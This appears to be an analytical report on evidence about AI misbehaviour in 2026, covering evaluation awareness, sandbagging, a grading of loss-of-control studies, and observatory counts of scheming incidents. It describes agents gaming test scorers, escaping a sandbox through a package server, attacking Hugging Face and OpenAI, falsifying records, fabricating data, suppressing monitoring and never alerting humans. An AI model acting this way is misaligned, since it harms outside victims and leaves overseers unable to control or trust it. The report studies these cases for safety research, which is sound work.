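In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models not to take covert actions, such as lying, withholding information or deliberately doing badly on a test. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that, in an evaluation covering more than 180 environments, the rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the training also made the models' written reasoning more explicit about the possibility that they were being tested.

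So the researchers edited the reasoning. Covert actions increased when they removed remarks about a test and decreased when they added them. At least some of the improvement therefore came from awareness of being tested. In another experiment, they gave a model a hidden goal of sabotaging a hypothetical "GPT-5". Training suppressed the goal, but adversarial prompts brought it back. This shows that safety training can leave a hidden goal in place, but because the researchers planted the goal themselves, it does not show that ordinary training creates one.

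Summerfield and colleagues doubted some of the early evidence for evaluation awareness, including a study in which models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. They pointed out that a program can sort indoor photographs from outdoor ones with no information about which room its own computer is in. This is a fair objection to the transcript study, but it is weaker against the editing experiment, where remarks about the model's own situation changed what it did next.

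Newer models make such remarks more often. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied a broader behavior they call metagaming, in which a model reasons about its situation, including how someone may be testing or scoring it. OpenAI reported that this reasoning increased during the training of o3 and newer models.

Agents can behave better in real use than their test results suggest. A study by OpenAI's Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, published in November 2026, compared six models' results on a test of whether agents respect warnings with similar cases from real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), all six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. In their reasoning, the models mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7%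 of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of cases from real use.

The likely explanation is that models often guessed wrong about what the test was for. When they correctly inferred that they should respect warnings, they succeeded 61.3% of the time. When they instead thought the test was whether they could resist prompt injection (malicious instructions planted in material that an agent reads), which would make a warning a trick to ignore, they succeeded only 22.8% of the time. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately, and that six models is a small sample.

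OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, posted on 3 December 2026, warns that evaluation awareness can make a developer overestimate or underestimate misconduct. It also reports that models with better scores on the warnings test still tended to do better in real use, so a test can be useful for ranking models even when its percentages are wrong.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an old model and a new one each break a rule in 5% of test runs. The old model recognises that it is being tested in half of its runs, and the new one in 90%. If recognising the test lowers the violation rate to 1%, the old model must break the rule in 9% of the runs it doesn't recognise as tests, and the new one in 41%. If recognition instead raises the rate to 5.5%, those figures are 4.5% and 0.5%. The unchanged 5% score could therefore mean that, when it doesn't recognise a test, the new model breaks the rule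 more than four times as often as the old one, or one-ninth as often.

GPT-6.2 Astra, one of OpenAI's newest models, is in a similar position. According to its system card (the safety document OpenAI publishes with a model), quoted by the blogger thezvi, it scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but showed more signs of recognizing that it was being tested. It was also more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. thezvi concludes that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow. The evasion results support his concern, but the similar scores alone don't, because the warnings study shows that tests can be wrong in either direction.

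Anthropic likewise says in its 2026 Risk Report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The report also discusses sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. A model could do this to improve its chances of deployment or to reduce the monitoring it faces. Anthropic now builds some tests from real internal transcripts to make them more realistic, but accepts that its methods for measuring whether models recognise tests are imperfect.

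Laboratory tests are hard to keep realistic. According to OpenAI, newer models are better at spotting inconsistent tool responses and obstacles that seem designed to test them, so a test that seemed real to one generation may look artificial to the next. Models can recognize even tests built from real conversations when another model simulates the tools. Fixed tests also miss some failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed failures that the company's existing pre-release tests hadn't captured.

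OpenAI gives auditor agents a lot of computing power to search for situations in which a model misbehaves. The agents change the task, watch what the model does and try again. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and trying to cross a sandbox boundary to recover lost data. Some models fabricated replacement records without telling the user. These results are recent and come from OpenAI's own models, so they are good evidence that such behaviour still occurs. They can't be used to estimate how often it occurs, because the auditors keep searching until something goes wrong.

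### How the October 2026 review graded the evidence

Uuk and colleagues graded this literature systematically. They chose 19 studies and eight properties that theorists associate with loss of control, such as self-preservation and strategic deception. Some studies bear on more than one property, so they made 25 assessments in all.

Three of the authors independently scored each assessment on whether the experiment measured what it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole of the property, and whether the result would generalise to real use. The possible scores were "reasonable", "proceed with caution" and "insufficient", and a majority vote settled most disagreements. One "insufficient" made an assessment speculative, whatever the experiment had found. At least two scores of "reasonable", with no "insufficient", made the property "highly plausible" or "highly implausible", depending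 on the result. The remaining assessments were "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible". The authors then combined the assessments for each property into a verdict.

| Property | Assessments for | Assessments against | Verdict |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Agency (acting and planning autonomously) | 3 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 1 | 1 | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralisation (learning an unintended goal that worked in training) | 1 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
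| Persuasion | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (knowing and using facts about oneself and one's circumstances) | 3 | 3 | Weakly implausible |
| Strategic deception | 6 | 1 | Weakly plausible |

They call loss of control as a whole "weakly plausible" too. This summarises the evidence across the eight properties. They didn't calculate it from the individual verdicts, because nobody has a validated model of how the properties combine.

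The scale measures the quality and direction of evidence, although the phrase sounds like a low probability. A flawless experiment that found agents tampering with their rewards once in ten thousand runs would earn "highly plausible", because it would be excellent evidence that the behaviour exists. A sloppy experiment would earn "speculative" even if every agent tampered. Neither label could be used to estimate the chance of a takeover.

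No study received a rating of "reasonable" for how well its results would generalise. Better studies could improve on that only up to a point, because the most realistic test of whether an agent would escape onto the internet is to give it a real opportunity, which no responsible researcher would do. The evidence on the most dangerous behaviours may therefore never be much better than weak, even if the danger is real.

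The grades also depend on who gives them. All three raters agreed on 60% of the scores, but most scores were "proceed with caution", which makes agreement easier. The paper estimates that a stricter rater would have called most of the properties speculative, and that a more generous one could have raised agency and strategic deception to "highly plausible". No property got a stronger positive verdict than "weakly plausible", although readers might suspect a lean towards alarm because two of the paper's six authors, including the lead author, work at the Future of Life Institute, which is concerned with risks from AI. The studies were also chosen partly for their influence, which the paper acknowledges favours striking results.

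The larger limitation is that Uuk and colleagues searched for studies only until August 2025 and graded evidence on models available by the middle of that year, so they missed PropensityBench, Anthropic's November study and all the tests of 2026 models. Their one negative verdict, on situational awareness, is the most outdated. It rests largely on models that failed tests of the ability in early 2025, but by November 2026, the output of OpenAI's models mentioned the test in more than half of the cases in the warnings study.

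## What happened when AI agents broke out of their limits in 2026?

In 2026 several AI developers accidentally gave their agents an opportunity to attack outside systems. The resulting incidents are the best evidence so far of how agents behave when the tools and the victims are real. The largest was the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' AI models and datasets.

In August OpenAI published a technical report on what its agents had done, and three outside researchers published a separate account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The researchers studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which tests AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research.

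### The test the agents were taking

OpenAI was running a set of 898 hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Each exercise gives an agent software with a particular flaw, which the agent must use to obtain a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. Under the instructions, an agent would fail if it got the flag any other way.

ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of its tasks can't be done because the specified flaw doesn't allow the attack. In OpenAI's own tests, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model.

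About 95% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and for collaboration between agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, with its usual safeguards against hacking turned off. The agents had no direct access to the internet, but they could fetch software from a shared package server, and they got out through it.

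### Two months of warnings

The behaviour began in training. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files that it couldn't open, so it tried to reach the internet by breaking into the package server. It failed, but left a file there. Four days later, another agent that was also missing a file left a note on the server asking whether anyone had it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, agents had reached the open internet through the server, partly using information from the notes.

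This first escape came six weeks before the July attack. An internal OpenAI team noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access around that time. On 26 June, agents gained administrator control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day and staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, but on-call responders advised that the test didn't need to stop.

On 4 July the agents' traffic overwhelmed the server, and OpenAI discovered that they had taken it over. The company rebuilt the server and closed the routes it had found. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand why the agents' communication mattered. The tests resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings, and OpenAI accepts that some of them could have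 prompted an earlier response.

### The message board

Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July. Late that day, one agent concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed other agents using the same server, so it left a request for help where they would see it. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had intended each to work alone.

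Within hours, the agents had worked out how to cheat by calculating the correct flag for any task without attacking anything. But they didn't rely on this method, because they had inferred from the ExploitGym paper that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. Much of what followed, including most of the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to get past that check. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had no such check, and the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the flags they had calculated.

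Hundreds of agents joined projects to fool the imagined check. One agent with a large budget handed out roughly a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active. The agents set up personal mailboxes and rules for vetoing one another's plans, and they added digital signatures after a case of mistaken identity. To get results that might help the others, some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances.

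This coordination was impressive but not always effective. Agents overwrote one another's work and confidently predicted events that didn't happen. By 13 July they still hadn't found a general way to beat the scorer, and the investigators find it hard to say how much of the coordination helped.

### The attack of 11 to 13 July

On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face login credentials openly available on the internet and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to get private data from Hugging Face's servers. That afternoon another agent ran its own commands on one of the company's machines. In under 13 hours, the agents went from controlling part of one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of computers.

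About 700 agents took part. Of the 533 that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined. OpenAI says they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production "workers" (programs that process data for its users), took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used another company's service to store material for the attack and broke into a customer's workspace at a cloud provider.

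Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, although early press reports, including one by Fortune (2026), said they were looking for answers to the test. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, about 60 were mainly trying to learn about the scorer, and about 30 were mainly after solutions or records of earlier attempts. These figures are approximate because an AI model sorted the agents and the investigators had no time to check its work closely. Either motive fits the argument that training teaches models to pursue scores.

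The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, but such misgivings rarely changed what they did. One justified continuing by writing, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part because it recognised the activity as malicious. A third vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to private data, calling it social engineering, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it.

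No agent told a human, and a search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. Some decided that reporting wasn't part of their task. Others wrote that they had no way to report, although they hadn't looked for one.

### How the attack ended

OpenAI's staff didn't know about the attack, so they didn't stop it. At around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Nobody has publicly explained why, but Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them. Activity had already fallen sharply when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

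Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its own data.

On 19 July, agents attacked OpenAI's own systems again. Some of them, running on a different unreleased model, used material left by earlier agents to regain control of the package server. Agents also took control of connected computers and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security-monitoring tool. This time an alert at 12:03 UTC led OpenAI to act, and its staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. On 20 July OpenAI linked the Hugging Face attack to its agents, told Hugging Face and began containing the agents. It informed the public the next day.

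Detection took 54 days from the first escape on 26 May to the alert of 19 July, or 11 days from the renewed escape on 8 July. Hugging Face cut the agents off about two days after they first ran commands on its machines. OpenAI's staff had seen parts of the problem in May, June and early July, so the company noticed that something was wrong before it understood what its agents were doing.

Both accounts have limitations. OpenAI was investigating itself, and it also chose the dates that the outside researchers could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. The researchers had six days on its premises. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read the transcripts, and they can't rule out that it misled them. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also pointed out the narrow range of dates,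 which excluded the escapes in May and the events of 19 July, when agents were attacking their own operator. But Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI answered their questions openly and supplied more data when asked.

### Other incidents

*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) collects 22 incidents that developers and testers reported between January 2025 and September 2026. Several, including the Hugging Face incident, began in hacking tests.

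In July, agents acted against real people and organisations during tests by the UK AI Security Institute. In some of the runs, a badly configured prompt had made a solvable task appear unsolvable to the agents.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached real organisations during its own hacking tests. Claude Opus 4.7 breached one in April, and Claude Mythos 5 published a software package outside the test. In both cases, the test's target matched a real system, so the agent may at first have misidentified the victim as part of the test. The third, an unreleased research model, broke into another machine after its intended target had expired after 24 hours, but stopped its attack when it identified the machine as unrelated to the task.

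On 18 June an OpenAI agent reached an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. OpenAI detected this on 11 August, 54 days later, and the public learned of it on 24 September. How serious it was is still disputed. Bouke cites an article in The Record, a security news outlet, with a headline about growing doubts that the agent had hacked the portal at all.

OpenAI disclosed six more cases in September. Two came from training, where agents used a dormant public wiki as a message board and posted users' images to public hosting sites. The other four came from internal tests. One involved a leaked access key and fabricated data. In another, an agent uploaded files so that it could cite them. In the third, agents shared material through public file-hosting services, and in the fourth, agents wrote to a shared repository when files they needed were missing. The fourth case appears to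 be part of the May activity that preceded the Hugging Face attack, so Bouke's 22 incidents aren't all independent.

In the table below, a dash marks a detail that Bouke doesn't give. "Under" marks the longest possible delay from the month of the incident to its disclosure. The last column shows where the known harm falls among Apollo's degrees of loss of control.

| Date | Setting | What the agent was pursuing | Time until noticed | Who stopped it | Harm | Degree |
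|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–20 July 2026, with escapes from 26 May | OpenAI hacking test | A way to fool the scorer | 11 days from 8 July, 54 from the first escape | Hugging Face, then OpenAI; many agents had already stopped for unknown reasons | Break-ins at Hugging Face and OpenAI; stolen credentials, data and code | Borderline between deviation and bounded |
| July 2026 | UK AI Security Institute hacking test | A solution that some agents wrongly thought didn't exist | Under 2 months | – | Actions against real people and organisations | Deviation |
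| April 2026 | Anthropic hacking test, Claude Opus 4.7 | A test target that coincided with a real system | Under 4 months | – | Breach of a real organisation | Deviation |
| 2026 | Anthropic hacking test, Claude Mythos 5 | A test target that coincided with a real system | – | – | Breach of a real organisation; unauthorised software package | Deviation |
| 2026 | Anthropic hacking test, research model | A test target that had expired | – | The agent itself | Breach of a real organisation | Deviation |
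| 18 June 2026 | OpenAI test | – | 54 days | – | Access to Australian Medicare statistics portal, extent disputed | Deviation |
| May and July 2026 | OpenAI training, two cases | – | Under 5 months | – | Misuse of a public wiki; users' images posted publicly | Deviation |
| October 2025 to May 2026 | OpenAI internal tests, four cases | Missing files, material to cite, shared results | Under a year | – | Public uploads, use of a leaked key, fabricated data, unauthorised writes | Deviation |

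### What the incidents have in common

Bouke describes an agent's run as a series of attempts. An attempt ends the run if the agent completes the task as authorised, stops safely (by reporting that the task is impossible or asking a human), or does something outside its limits that takes effect. Otherwise, the agent tries again until its budget runs out. The three outcomes are "competing hazards" because whichever comes first prevents the others.

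Call the chances of the three outcomes at each attempt s, g and e. If they stay constant and the number of attempts is unlimited, then:

probability of escape = e / (s + g + e), where e = a × b

Here a is the chance that the agent tries something out of bounds, and b is the chance that its surroundings let it succeed.

On an impossible task, s is zero. Suppose, as an invented example, that the agent has a 1% chance of escaping at each attempt (b) and never stops voluntarily. Over 100 attempts, its chance of escaping is 63%. If better containment halves b, this drops to 39%. If containment stays the same but the agent has a 9% chance of stopping safely at each attempt, it drops to 10%. In this example, making the agent willing to stop reduces the risk of escape more than halving b does.

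The Hugging Face case is strong evidence that impossible tasks matter. The 198 tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. If agents discussed 100 tasks in all, they discussed 47% of the unsolved tasks and 1% of the others. This comparison can't separate impossible tasks from very hard ones. In Bouke's wider collection, six of the 22 incidents involved tasks that the agent couldn't complete within its limits, and the reports on nine others don't make clear whether it could.

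The next condition is the lack of an acceptable way to stop. In 13 of the 22 incidents, the agent carried on when it could have stopped or asked for help. But in another hacking test, Google's Gemini ended all three of its intrusions once it recognised that the target was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also tried to abort its task, but the command didn't work because of a misconfiguration, and the model tried to give up seven more times.

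The ImpossibleBench experiment tested this condition more directly, using programming tasks with contradictory requirements. When researchers gave GPT-5 the option to flag a task for a human, an easy measure to add, its cheating rate dropped from 54% to 9% on one set of tasks. Bouke points out that the option may also have made the model less inclined to cheat.

Weak containment is the most common condition in the collection. In 20 of the 22 incidents, an agent's action had an effect outside its limits, and 19 involved an open route to the internet. These figures don't show how often containment fails, because developers mostly write incident reports about actions that got through, and nobody knows how many attempts their sandboxes blocked. In one experiment that counted both attempts and successes, a model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and carried them out in 41%, so its environment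 stopped it in about half of the runs where it tried.

Bouke's paper is a single-author preprint, and some of its classifications are uncertain. When a second reader assessed the same incidents, the two readers agreed in only 55% of cases on whether the task was possible. They mostly disagreed about whether to infer an answer that a report hadn't stated.

Only one of the 22 incidents happened in ordinary deployment, when an agent deleted a company's production database in July 2025. The other 21 came from training, evaluations and internal tests, partly because developers look for misconduct there. As a result, the collection contains almost nothing about agents that have spent months working for customers.

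### Negligence or loss of control?

Misra and Guerrero-Saade, the critics Gulf News quoted, attribute the July attack to training and poor security. OpenAI's report contains considerable evidence for their view. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. Such probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model.

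OpenAI had also left out safeguards that its customers get. In later experiments, the company found that its usual product instructions and tools could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise systems outside their task. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. These preliminary results come from OpenAI's own tests, but they suggest the behaviour depended heavily on the setting. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

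The computer scientist Stuart Russell and Christiano interpret the July events as a loss of control. Christiano thinks most of the steps of a takeover were present. The agents escaped, found one another, divided up the work, gathered credentials and computers, and attacked both an outside company and their operator. They also learned to falsify records of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in at least 96 transcripts, although all the false entries they saw were small tests.

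Many of these facts fit both interpretations. If training rewards breaking into things, an agent that does so is doing what it was trained to do, but it is also misaligned, because its developer wanted something else. Weak security explains how the agents got out, but not why they tried. Misra is right about the rewards, but the agents disobeyed instructions to use only the specified flaw, and many of them recognised this and carried on.

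Negligence explains much of how far the attack went, but not all of it. If OpenAI had stopped the test after the alert of 27 June and worked out what the agents were doing, the July attack would probably not have happened. OpenAI had rebuilt the package server and closed the known routes by 6 July, but agents got through it again within two days using a previously unknown flaw. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) warn that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI's own report treats the attack as a failure of both security and alignment, which seems most accurate.

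The transcripts also support Christiano's view that the agents weren't treating humans as an obstacle or trying to take control of everything. Nearly all the deception targeted automated graders and security checks. In the clearest attempts to mislead people, agents attached innocent-sounding descriptions to malicious changes at Hugging Face. When Hugging Face shut them out, some agents waited or just told the board that they had lost access.

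They also showed little interest in their own survival. In one experiment, an agent told a volunteer it could go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath", and the volunteer accepted. This doesn't support the idea that every agent will try to keep itself running. But agents that will sacrifice themselves for a shared project may keep that project going after their operator shuts some of them down.

The agents' apparent lack of hostility to humans is only weak evidence of how they would treat people who got in their way. OpenAI's staff didn't intervene during the attack on Hugging Face, so the agents never had to choose between accepting a shutdown and resisting one. The closest they came to such a test was on 19 July, when agents obtained the credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool more than two and a half hours after the tool had raised the alarm. OpenAI's staff began stopping the runs almost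 three hours later, and the investigators from METR and Redwood didn't examine what the agents were thinking in between.

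## How often do agents defy their operators, and is the rate rising?

Nearly all the incidents in Bouke's collection happened during development. The Loss of Control Observatory studies agents in ordinary use by looking for complaints about them online. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London research organisation, runs the Observatory with funding from the UK AI Security Institute. Several headlines about a surge in rogue agents are based on its counts.

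### How the Observatory finds and grades cases

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes a program that searches X, formerly Twitter, for posts that mention AI, contain a word suggesting misconduct or alarm, and include an image or a link to a shared chat. Between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026, the program collected 3,391,950 posts. A cheap language model, instructed to keep borderline posts, discarded about 95% of them. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the remaining 183,420 and scored each from 0 to 9 for the strength of its evidence.

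A post scores 5 if it shows clear evidence, such as a screenshot, and misconduct is a better explanation than an ordinary mistake. The evidence can still be partial, or the matter minor. A 9 requires unambiguous proof of serious, strategic and covert behaviour. The model is instructed to choose the lower score when in doubt, and to mark down jokes, advertising and cases that the user provoked. 895 posts scored 5 or more. Many described the same events, including 112 about one agent that deleted a user's email. Merging the duplicates left 698 incidents.

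The paper's 183,420 "transcripts" are only posts that the cheap model flagged as possibly relevant. Dividing 698 by 183,420 gives about 0.4%, which is roughly the share of flagged posts that held up, not the share of conversations in which an AI misbehaves.

Most of the 698 cases are minor. The minimum score for inclusion was 5, which 516 of them received. None scored 9, and the only 8 went to an agent that publicly shamed a volunteer programmer for rejecting its code. In more typical cases, agents got around a block on deleting files, forged a user's approval or claimed to have done work they hadn't done. The researchers call all these cases "scheming-related", but the label requires only either disobedience or concealment, so a case can qualify without any hidden aim. They also accept that some of the worst harms, such as deleted databases, may have come from an agent misunderstanding its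 instructions. Nearly all of these cases are deviations by Apollo's degrees.

To check the scoring, two people graded 52 posts, and the researchers compared their grades with those of Claude Opus 4.6. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the two people agreed with each other at 0.70, and the model agreed with their consensus at 0.77. That is a respectable result, but 52 posts are far too few to reveal rare errors that would matter across 183,420. If the model wrongly gave a 5 to just 0.2% of those posts, about 370 of the 895 would be false alarms. People reviewed mainly the highest-scoring cases. The total of 698 could therefore be well off, and it also leaves out misconduct that nobody posted.

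### What could explain a fivefold rise

The Observatory counted 65 incidents in its first 32 days and 319 in its last 32, a 4.9-fold increase. The midpoints of those periods are 120 days apart, so the count grew by about 49% a month. The researchers' estimate, which also uses the days in between, is 47%. False alarms can't explain this increase, because they should have grown roughly in line with the number of posts the scoring model read, which rose only 1.7-fold.

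Three quantities multiply to give the count:

incidents counted = agents in use × incidents per agent × share of incidents that reach the count

Only the middle quantity measures how readily agents defy their operators. The growth in posts gives a rough idea of how much the last one changed. If people became 1.7 times as likely to post about AI misconduct, the product of the other two rose about 2.9-fold. In that case, incidents per agent rose by about 45% if the number of agents in use doubled over those four months, barely changed if it tripled, and fell by more than a quarter if it quadrupled.

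Shaffer Shane and colleagues have no usage figures, so they can't tell which of these cases applies. They note that OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents, and several new coding models launched during the period. It seems quite possible that use tripled among people who post about agents on X.

The 1.7 is a rough correction too. It may be too large, since worse behaviour would itself lead people to post more, and dividing by the number of posts then removes some of the real increase. It may also be too small, because the scoring requires a screenshot or a shared chat, and users may have learned to attach better evidence. Coding agents also keep a written record of their commands that is easy to screenshot. Merging duplicates doesn't remove the effect of publicity either, because someone who reads about another person's deleted inbox may then post their own story.

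The researchers corrected for this more carefully, controlling for the daily volume of posts about AI misconduct and of negative posts about AI. Their result implies growth of about 27% a month, compared with 47% before any correction. On a logarithmic scale, talk about AI accounts for nearly two fifths of the rise. The rest comes from some mix of growing use, better evidence and worse behaviour, but nobody can work out the proportions from posts on X.

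### The count since March

The Observatory found 306 incidents in July 2026, up from 158 in June, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese report on CLTR's August update. If the count had kept growing at 47% a month, it would have reached roughly 1,900 in July. Headlines saying that rogue-agent incidents nearly doubled in a month are accurate, but June's count was low compared with the previous winter.

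DoNews' *英国AI失控事件激增* (2026) reports a record of 11.3 incidents a day over the 30 days to 7 August, or about 339 in all. According to its disclaimer, an AI model wrote the article, so the figure needs some caution.

| Period | Incidents | Per day |
|---|---:|---:|
| 12 October – 12 November 2025 | 65 | 2.0 |
| 9 February – 12 March 2026 | 319 | 10.0 |
| June 2026 | 158 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 306 | 9.9 |
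| 9 July – 7 August 2026 | about 339 | 11.3 |

DoNews also gives a running total of 1,664 incidents by 9 August. The British newspaper Eastern Eye says a total of more than 1,600 covers 2026 alone, while DoNews implies that its total covers the whole project. Either way, the Observatory found an average of 6 to 9 incidents a day from mid-March to early August, a lower rate than in the month before.

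The count rose steeply over the winter, fell in the spring and returned to its old peak in July, assuming the Observatory didn't change its search terms or scoring. If people were also using more agents in July than in March, incidents per agent probably fell, unless users had become less likely to report them.

Publicity is an obvious alternative explanation for the July increase. News of the Hugging Face attack broke a week into the record 30 days, giving anyone whose agent misbehaved after that a new reason to post about it. *Число сообщений о «взбесившихся ИИ-агентах» почти удвоилось за месяц* (2026), a Russian report on the same update, mentions that the share of cases with more serious consequences also rose. That is harder to attribute to publicity, which might be expected to bring in more trivial complaints and so lower that share. But agents with wider permissions can do more damage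 without being any more disobedient.

### Why a count is not a rate

The rate of scheming is the number of incidents divided by the number of interactions in which a model could have schemed, including those in which it didn't. Ten incidents a day would be alarming from a thousand agents but remarkably few from a hundred million. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that they can't supply the number of interactions.

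The numerator is also incomplete, because an incident is counted only if a user notices it, recognises it as odd, is free to talk about it and uses X. Most people who posted this year's cases were software developers, according to Eastern Eye, so the count is weak evidence about agents in hospitals or banks. It also over-represents clumsy deception, since users can't post about lies they don't detect. The true number is almost certainly higher, but this doesn't show whether it is rising.

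Users may notice a smaller share of misconduct as agents improve. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists in security and AI for *Signals in the Noise* and found that people check an agent's output less critically once it has proved useful. The count could therefore fall while misconduct increased. They still recommend collecting transcripts from the public as one of the best methods available to outsiders. Shaffer Shane advised on their paper, however, so they aren't independent judges of the method.

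Other public collections have the same problem. The AI Incident Database, which draws heavily on news reports, added 148 entries between May and July 2026. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, warns that clusters of entries don't measure how often harm occurs. The database had also captured only a small fraction of the Observatory's cases.

Developers are better placed to measure the rate because they hold the logs. A company can check a million of its agents' runs for violations, then divide the number of violations by the number of runs. Hsu and Arnesen's study at OpenAI did something similar for real use of Codex, measuring how often models respected warnings. This gives a rate per warning, so converting it to violations per day would require knowing how often agents encounter warnings.

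Monitoring figures also need human checks. Suppose a million runs contain ten real violations, and an automatic monitor catches all ten but wrongly flags one harmless run in a thousand. It will raise about 1,010 alarms, and a company that published them all as violations would overstate the rate a hundredfold. Missed violations are more worrying than false alarms. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the lawsuit refers to OpenAI's report, in early October, that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. A developer whose agents can do that may know how many runs took place but undercount the violations.

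### California's 80 incidents

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he called the July attack "only one of 80 known incidents".

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 such incidents by the time of the lawsuit. These incidents were not necessarily successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations.

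OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem, including publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards. He didn't dispute the number in the passages the AP quoted.

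If the complaint is right, the public had heard about at most a third of the cases at the company that had published the most detailed account of a breakout. That is a good reason to distrust any trend in disclosed incidents, because the number can rise when a company discloses a larger share of its cases, even if its agents are behaving better.

The 80 is still a count rather than a rate, and the coverage of the lawsuit doesn't say how many test runs it came from. Eighty out of ten thousand would be a far higher rate than 80 out of a hundred million. The count also doesn't reflect how many agents were involved in each incident, so the July attack counts once, although about 700 agents took part.

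### From one agent's risk to a company's

With a denominator, researchers could estimate a hazard rate, the chance of an event per unit of exposure. A convenient unit for agents is the agent-day, meaning one agent running for one day. If the hazard is constant and agents misbehave independently of one another, then:

chance of at least one event = 1 − e^(−h × A × t)

Here h is the hazard per agent-day, A is the number of agents, t is the number of days and e is about 2.718. The product h × A × t is the expected number of events.

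Suppose, for illustration, that an agent does something serious once in a million agent-days. A company with 30,000 agents, like Anthropic, would accumulate 2.7 million agent-days in 90 days, so it should expect 2.7 serious events and would have about a 93% chance of at least one. The risk for any particular agent over the same period would be about one in 11,000. An operator with a single agent could therefore reasonably call it safe even if the company that built it is very likely to have an incident within months.

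By the same arithmetic, incidents can become more common even as agents become more trustworthy. If the company increased its fleet to 150,000 agents and halved each agent's hazard, it should expect 6.75 serious events in the next 90 days, more than twice as many as before.

An average hazard can also hide large differences between settings. OpenAI, for example, ran its hacking tests without some of the safeguards its customers get. If 1% of agent-days lacked such safeguards and carried 100 times the hazard of the rest, they would produce about half of all incidents. A company could then cause a jump in incidents by running more hacking tests, even if its models hadn't changed.

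### What a clean record can prove

A company that has seen no serious events can't conclude that its hazard is zero. If the hazard is h per agent-day, the chance of seeing no events in N agent-days is about e^(−h × N), which drops to 5% when h × N is 3. By this "rule of three", a company that has seen no events in N agent-days can be 95% confident that its hazard is below 3/N.

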